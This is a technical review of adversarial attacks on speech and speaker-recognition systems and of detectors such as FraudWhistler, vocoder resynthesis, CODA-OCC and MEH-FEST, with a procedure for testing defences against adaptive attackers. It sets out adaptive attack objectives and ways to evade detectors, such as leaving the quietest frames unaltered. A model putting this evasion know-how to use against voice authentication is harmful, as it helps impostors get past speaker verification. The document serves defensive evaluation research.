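The closest published test of disagreement between cuts comes from speech recognition. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) transcribes the opening portion of a recording, for example the first half, and compares the result with the same length of text from the start of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two mostly agree. An attacker usually optimises the perturbation for the whole recording, so the first half of the audio may not produce the first half of the sentence. In one case, the full transcript was "this is an adversarial example", but the first half alone came out as "thes on adequate".

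The tests used DeepSpeech and measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged, at every possible limit for flagging a recording. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked recording looks less consistent than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The share of attacks caught depends on how many false alarms the operator tolerates, so an AUC of 0.85 does not mean that the detector catches 85% of attacks.

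Against attackers who ignored the detector, cutting at the halfway point gave an AUC of about 0.93. Yang and colleagues then let the attacker optimise for the whole recording and its opening together:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\Big(\ell(x+\delta,\,t) + \ell\big((x+\delta)_k,\,t_k\big)\Big).$$

*t* is the sentence the attacker wants, the subscript *k* marks the opening portion of the audio or the sentence, and ℓ is the transcription loss. The table shows the AUC when disagreement is measured in word errors. A random cut keeps between 20% and 80% of the recording.

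| Cuts the attacker covers | Detector cuts at 1/2 | At 2/3 | At 3/4 | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| 2/3 | 0.932 | 0.611 | 0.956 | 0.879 |
| 1/2 and 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 |
| Five cuts, from 1/2 to 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.873 |

This comes close to directly testing the effect of timing knowledge, because the model and the type of attack stay the same and only the cuts change. An attacker who knows the detector's single cut point lowers the AUC to about 0.61, not far above guessing. If the attacker prepares for one cut and the detector uses another, the AUC stays above 0.85, whether the detector's cut is fixed or random.

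Yang and colleagues' own results suggest that random cuts are not robust in all cases, contrary to their conclusion. When the detector cut at random, its AUC fell with each cut added to the attack, from 0.89 with one to 0.73 with five. Even against this detector, an attack optimised over random cuts did worse than one covering five fixed cuts, so the random-cut attack was probably badly tuned. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later reported attacks that produced the chosen sentence and passed this detector every time, even with random cuts.

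### What could replace the transcript

Each half of a recording should be matched to the same speaker as the whole, even though it contains only part of the transcript. A speaker recogniser could therefore compare the embeddings of the two halves with each other, or score both against the enrolled voice. If a half-second perturbation falls early in a 4 s recording, it fills 25% of the first half and none of the second, so the halves may disagree. If the perturbation runs through the whole recording, both halves may match the target equally well.

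It is probably easier to make an attack consistent across cuts in speaker recognition than in transcription. Yang and colleagues also tried perturbing the two parts of a recording separately and joining them. This failed, because DeepSpeech interprets each part in the context of the other. With plain pooling, the mean over two equal halves is simply

$$\mu = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2},$$

apart from a few frames at the join. Two halves that each resemble the target will therefore probably still resemble it when joined.

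### Which alterations expose an attack

In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a detector that spots attacks on speaker recognition by looking for unstable scores. They first compared 15 ways of altering a recording on ECAPA-TDNN. For each, they measured how much more the alteration lowered the score of an attacked recording than that of a genuine one. A larger gap makes attacks easier to spot, and a negative gap means the attacked recording's score fell less than the genuine one's.

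| Alteration | Gap if the attacker ignores it | Gap if the attacker adapts | Used in the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time shift | 0.11 | −0.001 | No |
| Speed change | 0.34 | −0.18 | No |
| Dropping chunks of audio | 0.38 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Dropping frequencies | 0.39 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Added echoes | 0.47 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Rounding the samples | 0.61 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Compression | 0.64 | 0.23 | Yes |
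| Added noise | 0.68 | 0.59 | Yes |

The time shift is the alteration most like moving the cut, and it barely exposed the attack. We would expect roughly this result with pooling if the shift keeps most of the audio. It also suggests an ordinary gradient attack on a speaker recogniser can still work after a shift it was not trained for, at least when speech and perturbation move together. The evidence is only suggestive because Wang and colleagues report an average score gap rather than a success rate. They also don't say how far they shifted the audio or whether they tried fractions of a hop.

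### How FraudWhistler decides

With the published settings, the detector works as follows:

1. It makes eight altered copies: two with different noise levels, two with different amounts of rounding, and one for each of the other four alterations.
2. The recogniser scores every copy, and the detector subtracts the original's score from each.
3. The detector calculates the variance, range, mean and maximum of these differences. It also compares the two noise levels with each other, and likewise the two rounding levels.
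4. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around genuine examples only, flags any recording that falls outside it.

Wang and colleagues trained the boundary on 700 genuine examples and tested it on 300 other genuine examples and 500 attacked recordings made with five algorithms. They compared it with *WaveGuard* and the temporal-dependency test. The table shows percentages for speaker verification.

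| Detector | Attacks flagged | Attacks stopped | Genuine recordings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.6 | 99.7 |
| FraudWhistler | 87.8 | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| WaveGuard | 80.6 | 80.6 | 92.0 |
| Temporal dependency | 43.6 | 58.6 | 94.7 |

An attack counts as stopped if the detector flags it or if it fails to fool the recogniser. The headline accuracy of 98.7% is the average share of attacks stopped across verification and two identification tasks. FraudWhistler flagged between 86% and 94% of attacks, and most of those it missed failed to fool the recogniser. In verification, 2.4% of all attacks got through, compared with 83.4% without a detector. With the detector, the system also turned away about 5% more genuine recordings.

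The temporal-dependency test flagged only 44% to 50% of attacks across the three tasks. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they adapted a test of transcripts to speaker scores, so the result is weak evidence about cutting in general. The test was especially weak against universal perturbations, which fits the idea that an attack spread through the whole recording affects each part in the same way.

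Detecting disagreement requires scores, because decisions alone are too coarse. A version of FraudWhistler that recorded only whether each copy changed the decision accepted just 31% of genuine recordings in verification. Heavy noise can push a genuine recording's score below the threshold, and without scores the detector can't distinguish a small drop from a large one.

The detector may also be slower than it seems. Wang and colleagues report that it adds 3.4 ms to a recogniser that takes 178.6 ms, but the added time appears to cover only making the copies and classifying the result. Scoring eight copies in sequence would add another 1.4 s, though a system could score them in parallel.

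Wang and colleagues also played the attacks through a loudspeaker. With the detector, at least 97% of them failed at every distance tested. But with 60 dB of background noise, at least 95% failed without any detector, so the results in loud noise are weak evidence of how well the detector works.

### FraudWhistler against an attacker who knows it

The adaptive attacker optimises the perturbation to work on the original and after all six kinds of alteration:

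$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}(x+\delta) + \sum_{i=1}^{6} c_i\,\mathcal{L}\big(d_i(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $d_i$ is an alteration, $c_i$ is its weight, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the recogniser's output gets closer to the target speaker. The attacker averages over the random alterations and uses an approximate gradient for rounding.

The reported worst-case accuracy of 84% comes from the perturbation size at which the detector and 31 human listeners were equally good at spotting attacks. The detector did worse with louder perturbations, and about 75% of attacks succeeded when the perturbation was slightly less than 15 dB below the speech. Wang and colleagues argue that people would notice perturbations this loud, but nobody is listening on an unattended phone line or app.

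The attack may also have been weaker than the formula suggests. The published algorithm alters the speech first and then adds the perturbation, giving $d_i(x)+\delta$ instead of $d_i(x+\delta)$. If the code did the same, it never rounded the perturbation or dropped parts of it during optimisation. Correcting this could raise the attack's success rate.

### Score changes after resynthesis

A simpler detector, from *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (Wu, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), makes just one copy of the recording by passing it through a vocoder, which some defences use to clean audio. It then measures the change in score, |*s* − *s*′|. A vocoder trained on real speech should reproduce genuine recordings closely but lose some of the perturbation.

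The experiments used the 37,720 trials in the VoxCeleb1 test list. The table shows the percentage of attacked recordings flagged. The perturbation limit ε is apparently in steps of 16-bit audio. Griffin–Lim is an older method for rebuilding a waveform and needs no training.

| Resynthesis | Genuine recordings flagged | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder | 1% | 81.6 | 94.8 | 98.9 |
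| Vocoder | 0.1% | 68.6 | 88.6 | 96.0 |
| Vocoder trained on other speech | 1% | 70.2 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| Griffin–Lim | 1% | 56.1 | 75.0 | 88.0 |

The vocoder was much more useful for detecting attacks than for undoing them. At ε = 10, the equal error rate was still 52.2% after resynthesis, but the scores changed enough to detect attacks with an AUC of 0.991.

Even so, false alarms can outnumber detected attacks. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 attempts are attacks with ε = 10. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags about 95 attacks and 999 genuine recordings.

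The detector works only if copying the audio damages the attack, because otherwise the score does not change. When Wu, Hsu and colleagues replaced the vocoder with a smoothing filter, the detector flagged 68.6% of attacks at ε = 5 but only 34.5% at ε = 20, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. The stronger perturbations probably survived the filter, so the score stayed high. An attacker might also be able to optimise perturbations to survive the vocoder, but Wu, Hsu and colleagues left such attacks to future work.

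Later detectors use the same score difference but rebuild the audio in other ways. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares 15 neural codecs, networks that compress and restore audio, and reports that a detector using the best one outperformed seven earlier detectors. *MDD* (2025) rebuilds the audio with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and sets its limit using only clean recordings. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* cautions that the right limit may vary between recognisers and kinds of recording.

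### Detection after playback through air

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (September 2025) tests this caution on a much larger scale. Its dataset, AdvSV 2.0, contains 629,735 attacked recordings, or about 800 hours. Some attacks target one of four recognisers and others target three at once. The researchers played the attacks through three loudspeakers in a soundproof studio and recorded them on three phones 30 cm away.

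Playback weakened attacks on some recognisers far more than on others. White-box attacks succeeded every time when fed to the recognisers as files. After playback, they still succeeded every time on ECAPA-TDNN, but only 33.5% of the time on RawNet3, which learns its features directly from the waveform. Optimising the RawNet3 attack through a network that simulates playback raised its success rate to 66.9%.

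The study's baseline, the vocoder detector of Wu, Hsu and colleagues, missed 30% of attacks. The 2021 tests measured the score change on the recogniser that the attacker had targeted. Most attacks in AdvSV 2.0 target other recognisers and may hardly change the score of the one used for checking. Some of the missed attacks are probably harmless to that recogniser, because the dataset includes failed attempts.

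The study's own detector, CODA-OCC, uses features from several layers of wav2vec 2.0, a large pretrained speech network, rather than speaker scores. For each layer, it learns a small sphere around genuine speech and flags recordings that fall outside. Contrastive training keeps the spheres for different layers apart, so that each layer contributes different information. The detector also uses domain alignment, which brings together the features of genuine speech from two sources, audiobooks and online videos.

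The table shows percentages. The equal error rate here balances missed attacks against false alarms.

| Detector | Equal error rate | Genuine audiobooks flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder score change | 19.8 | 5.2 | 17.3 | 30.0 |
| Spheres, trained on audiobooks | 37.4 | 8.0 | 65.7 | 38.1 |
| With contrastive training | 18.1 | 2.9 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| With both additions (CODA-OCC) | 11.2 | 2.6 | 19.9 | 11.2 |

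The basic detector flagged most genuine videos as attacks because they did not sound like audiobooks. CODA-OCC still flagged one in five, even though it was trained on other genuine recordings from the same collection. Its performance on a new source, such as phone calls, is unknown.

CODA-OCC may also have learned to detect loudspeaker playback. About 93% of the attacked recordings in AdvSV 2.0 went through a loudspeaker and a phone, while the genuine recordings came straight from their original collections. Testing CODA-OCC on unaltered speech played through the same equipment would show how much of the detection depends on the perturbation.

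### Which detectors vary the timing

| Detector | What it changes | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal dependency | Removes the end of the recording | Changes the length; start and frame positions stay the same |
| FraudWhistler | Mostly sound quality | Silences some stretches; the cut stays the same |
| Vocoder, neural codec or diffusion model | Sound quality | No deliberate change |
| CODA-OCC | Nothing; examines the recording once | None |

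None of these detectors deliberately moves the start of the segment. FraudWhistler comes closest among the speaker recognition detectors. It silences 50 to 150 stretches of up to 1,000 samples each, so an attack can't depend on any one moment.

A defence could also compare the original speaker score with the score after moving the frames by half a hop, though this has not been tested. The shift keeps almost all of the speech, and it hardly affected clean recordings in the speech recognition tests by Gong, Yan and colleagues. The score of a short genuine recording should therefore remain stable, unlike in the crop example, and a large change would be suspicious whatever the recording's length. An attacker who had optimised for every frame position would probably still pass.

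## Evaluating a defence against an attacker who knows it

Testing a defence against an adaptive attack is necessary but often not enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes successful attacks on thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Each attack needed careful tuning to its defence, so a tester can't run a standard tool and trust the result. A fixed procedure still helps, because it lets the tester tell how much of an attack's low success rate is due to the defence and how much to a weak attack.

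### A procedure for a research copy

The tests should run on a copy of the recogniser separate from any live service. The tester needs the operator's permission and recordings from speakers who have agreed to this use.

1. Freeze the recogniser and the defence, including weights, software versions and settings. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the defence changes after a test, the attacker gets to adapt to the new version.
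2. Record the timing rules: where segments start, how long they are, how the system fills short recordings, the frame length and hop, and whether silence removal comes before or after framing. For random choices, record the distribution and whether the system draws by sample or by frame.
3. Divide the speakers into three groups, one for setting thresholds, one for developing attacks and one for the final results.
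4. Set every system's threshold by the same rule, such as accepting 1% of impostors on clean audio, and then leave it alone.
5. Vary the segment offset with the speech offset fixed, then the reverse, then both together. Include fractions of a hop, and run the voice activity detector again each time.
6. Build attacks at each of the four levels of timing knowledge, with the same limit on the perturbation and the same amount of computing.
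7. Run the finished attacks once on the third group of speakers.

Step 4 also matters for detectors. *MDD* compares detectors at fixed false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, and *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification* (2023) sets the detection threshold by the share of genuine recordings the detector flags, so neither rule depends on which attack is used.

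To give attacks equal computing, the tester should match their total number of gradients rather than their number of steps, because an attacker who averages over 20 random windows computes 20 gradients per step. This limit is only for making the comparison fair. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. After the matched comparison, the tester should therefore continue every attack until doubling the steps no longer raises its success rate. That final rate is the better estimate of how robust the defence is.

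*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), a study of disguising network traffic, uses a similar graded set of five attackers. The main test trains a new attacker from scratch for each defence. Another test reuses this attacker, without further training, on fresh random output from the same defence. A speaker recognition test needs the same check, because an attack optimised for 20 windows may fail on a new one.

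### Controls and measurements

Each control rules out a different explanation for the result.

- Clean audio at every offset shows how often the system accepts impostors or rejects genuine speakers without an attack.
- Random noise with the same energy as the perturbation shows whether the attack does more than add noise. The tester should match the energy inside the segment, since a shift can push part of the perturbation outside it. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 draws per example. If noise succeeds on recordings where the optimised attack fails, the attack needs improving.
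- The unshifted attack on the undefended recogniser shows whether the attack works at all. If it rarely succeeds there, its failure at other offsets reveals nothing about timing.

For a randomised defence, Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the random choice and attacking that one version. An attack that still fails is probably faulty. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and check whether the success rate falls. Raising the perturbation limit should never lower the success rate, and an attack with no limit should eventually reach 100%. If an attack that uses only scores beats one that uses gradients, the defence may be hiding useful gradients without removing the weakness. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, because a completely ineffective defence could pass every check.

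The results should include attack success at each offset, rejections of genuine speakers at the fixed threshold and the equal error rate on clean audio. They should also include the delay and the computation required, for the attacker as well as the operator. The delay includes the time taken to collect any extra speech the defence needs. If a system used to decide after 4 s of speech and now needs 8 s, the user waits 4 s longer, however fast the software is.

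### An invented result

Suppose a recogniser uses the first 4 s of every 8 s recording. A proposed defence instead picks a 4 s window at random, with early windows more likely than late ones. The tester attacks 400 recordings, each from a different impostor. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Measurement | First 4 s | Random window |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors accepted, clean audio | 1% | 1% |
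| Impostors accepted, noise of equal energy | 1% | 1% |
| Success of an attack built for the first 4 s | 92% | 24% |
| Success if the attacker knows the rule | – | 71% |
| Success if the attacker also knows the distribution | – | 78% |
| Success if the attacker knows the actual window | – | 90% |
| Genuine speakers rejected | 3% | 5% |
| Equal error rate, clean audio | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Added delay | – | 1 ms |
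| Gradients computed per attack | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In a test with only the uninformed attacker, the defence would appear to lower the attack's success rate from 92% to 24%. But 47 of those 68 percentage points disappear once the attacker knows that the window is random, which an attacker could learn from the documentation.

The operator gains 7 percentage points, from 71% to 78%, by hiding the distribution, and another 12, to 90%, by hiding the window chosen on each attempt. Only the second secret is safe to rely on. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence if the operator can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A fresh random window meets both conditions. A secret but fixed cut may not, because an attacker could look for it by submitting recordings with different amounts of silence in front.

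The difference between 90% and 92% is too small to interpret with 400 recordings, so a known random window is about as easy to attack as the old fixed one. Against an attacker who knows the rule and the distribution, the defence lowers the attack's success rate by 14 percentage points, but the system also rejects two more genuine speakers in every hundred. In the control, noise of the same energy has no effect, which shows that the attack succeeds because of how the perturbation is shaped.

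The old attack may also succeed nearly always in some early windows, even though its average success rate is 24%, and an attacker who can retry needs only one such window. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible, partly because attackers can retry and partly because robustness often does not depend on randomness.

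### How many recordings a test needs

For *n* independent attempts with success rate *p*, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If an attack succeeds in 50% of 200 attempts, the 95% margin of error is ±7 percentage points. Success rates of 50% and 43%, each measured over 200 attempts, could easily come from equally strong defences.

To detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power, which means that the test would notice a real fall of this size four times out of five, each group needs about

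$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts. For a fall from 50% to 40%, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 per group.

Testing the same recordings with and without the defence can reduce this number considerably. Suppose the defence stops the attack on 12% of recordings but makes it succeed on another 2% where it failed before. The attack's success rate again falls by 10 points, but about 110 recordings are enough to detect the fall, because the comparison depends only on the recordings whose outcome changes.

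Attempts at different offsets of one recording are not independent, just as the crops in a vote are not, because they share the same voice, target and perturbation. For a similar problem with images, Sharad and colleagues credit the attacker with only one altered version of each original, since trivial variants of a successful image will probably succeed too.

If the outcomes at two offsets of the same recording have correlation ρ, then *n* recordings at *m* offsets each are worth about

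$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. For example, 40 recordings at 25 offsets give 1,000 attempts. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth only 77, and the interval around 50% is ±11 points instead of the ±3 that a naive calculation gives. Extra offsets are useful for plotting success by offset, but a more precise overall rate takes more recordings.

It also takes more speakers, because attempts that use the same person's recordings tend to succeed or fail together. A simple way to allow for this is to draw speakers at random with replacement, keep each speaker's attempts together and recalculate the success rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If each attempt pairs an impostor with a target, the resampling should include both impostors and targets.

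### The MEH-FEST sequence

*On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chen, 2022) follows an attack and a detector through several rounds of adaptation. The attack is FAKEBOB, the score-based method from the SpeakerGuard tests. The detector, MEH-FEST, relies on pauses. Speech has little energy above 7 kHz and a pause has almost none, but FAKEBOB's perturbation spreads through the whole recording like faint noise. MEH-FEST measures the energy between 7 and 8 kHz in every 25 ms frame and takes the lowest value. It flags the recording if that value is more than three standard deviations above the mean for 480 clean recordings.

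At first, the attacker knew nothing about the detector, MEH-FEST. FAKEBOB fooled an older statistical recogniser in 90% of attempts while changing no sample by more than 0.002 of full scale. MEH-FEST flagged all of these attacks and none of 120 clean test recordings.

In the next round, the attacker knew how MEH-FEST chooses its frame and left the quietest one unaltered. That frame then matched the clean recording, so the detector no longer worked. The attacker's success rate stayed near 90%, and the attacks took only 3% longer.

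Chen responded by measuring the second-quietest frame, at least four hops away from the quietest so that the two did not overlap. The attacker could then leave two frames alone, the detector could measure the third, and so on. Throughout the table, the detector measures the next-quietest frame after those the attacker leaves alone. Running times are for the whole set of attacks. The last two columns give clean recordings flagged and attacks missed, first with the usual limit and then with one Chen chose by hand.

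| Frames left alone | Attack success | Running time | Flagged / missed, usual limit | Flagged / missed, limit chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 31 h | 0% / 0% | – |
| 1 | 90.7% | 32 h | 0% / 0% | – |
| 10 | 90.0% | 33 h | 1.7% / 0% | – |
| 20 | 86.8% | 38 h | 2.5% / 60.3% | 5.8% / 0.4% |
| 30 | 85.4% | 40 h | 0% / 100% | 15.8% / 17.5% |
| 40 | 81.7% | 47 h | 2.5% / 100% | 23.3% / 23.5% |
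| 50 | 76.9% | 55 h | 5.8% / 100% | 34.2% / 32.5% |

The detector appears to succeed in the first three rows only because the attacker knows the previous version and not the current one. By the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a detector that measures the 11th-quietest frame should be tested against an attacker who leaves 11 frames unchanged. Chen reports that such an attack avoids detection. The attacker also needs little extra time in the early rounds, since leaving ten frames unchanged added only 6% to the running time.

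From 20 frames on, the usual limit fails even against an attacker who is one frame behind. The limit rose from 0.006 for the 21st-quietest frame to 1.73 for the 31st, probably because short recordings have too few pauses. Thirty-one frames four hops apart span at least 1.2 s, so in a short recording some of them must contain speech. Chen reduced the missed attacks by choosing new limits by hand, but did so after examining the same cases, so the resulting rates are probably optimistic. At 50 frames, the detector still flagged a third of clean recordings.

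The missed attacks also include ones that failed to fool the recogniser. An operator needs to know what share of attacks both fool the recogniser and escape the detector. Based on the published rates, this share could be anywhere from about 9% to 32% at 50 frames with the limit chosen by hand.

Chen also tried a quieter attack, with changes of at most 0.00025. Its success rate fell to 42% and the running time rose to 144 hours, but MEH-FEST missed 93% of the recordings. At least 35% of all attempts therefore got past both the recogniser and the detector. Adding faint random noise to the input lowered the success rate from 42% to 7% and raised the equal error rate only from 6.2% to 6.6%. However, the attacker had built these perturbations on a recogniser without the noise, so this was again a test against an attacker who didn't know about the defence.

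The samples are small. Each round has roughly 470 attacks, but they come from only 100 recordings by four impostors. There were no false alarms in 120 clean recordings, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%. The highest value for a clean test recording was 1.51 × 10⁻⁴, just under the limit of 1.52 × 10⁻⁴.

The attacker and the detector also used the same frame positions. If the system trimmed the recording before running the detector, the detector's frames might include some audio the attacker had changed. Chen did not test this. A fair test would also include an attacker who knows about the trimming and allows for it.

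Testing a defence against several kinds of attack can reveal weaknesses that a single attack would miss. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, found that MEH-FEST detected FAKEBOB well but detected two gradient attacks poorly. MEH-FEST's area under the curve appears to be 0.98 to 0.99 for FAKEBOB and 0.69 to 0.86 for the gradient attacks, although the labels in the results are ambiguous. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

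### Common faults

- The tester uses one fixed offset. A defence that moves the cut can then look strong simply because the attack does not fit the new position, as happened with the mismatched cut points in the tests by Yang and colleagues.
- The thresholds change after the attack. If the tester chooses a new limit for each attack, the results describe an operator who knows in advance which attack is coming. A tester who thinks the limit needs changing should choose it on separate speakers, freeze it and let the attacker adapt again.
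- The budgets are unequal. An informed attacker who gets too few gradients, which is a particular risk with random defences such as SpeakerGuard's feature compression, may look no better than an uninformed one. The opposite mistake is to allow the informed attacker a louder perturbation, which makes knowledge of the timing seem more valuable than it is.
- The attacker may not model the randomness. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the fresh draw. A tester who withholds the distribution as well is testing whether the defence can stay secret. Results for an attacker who knows the actual draw are useful as an upper limit, but they overstate the risk if the system really does draw afresh each time.
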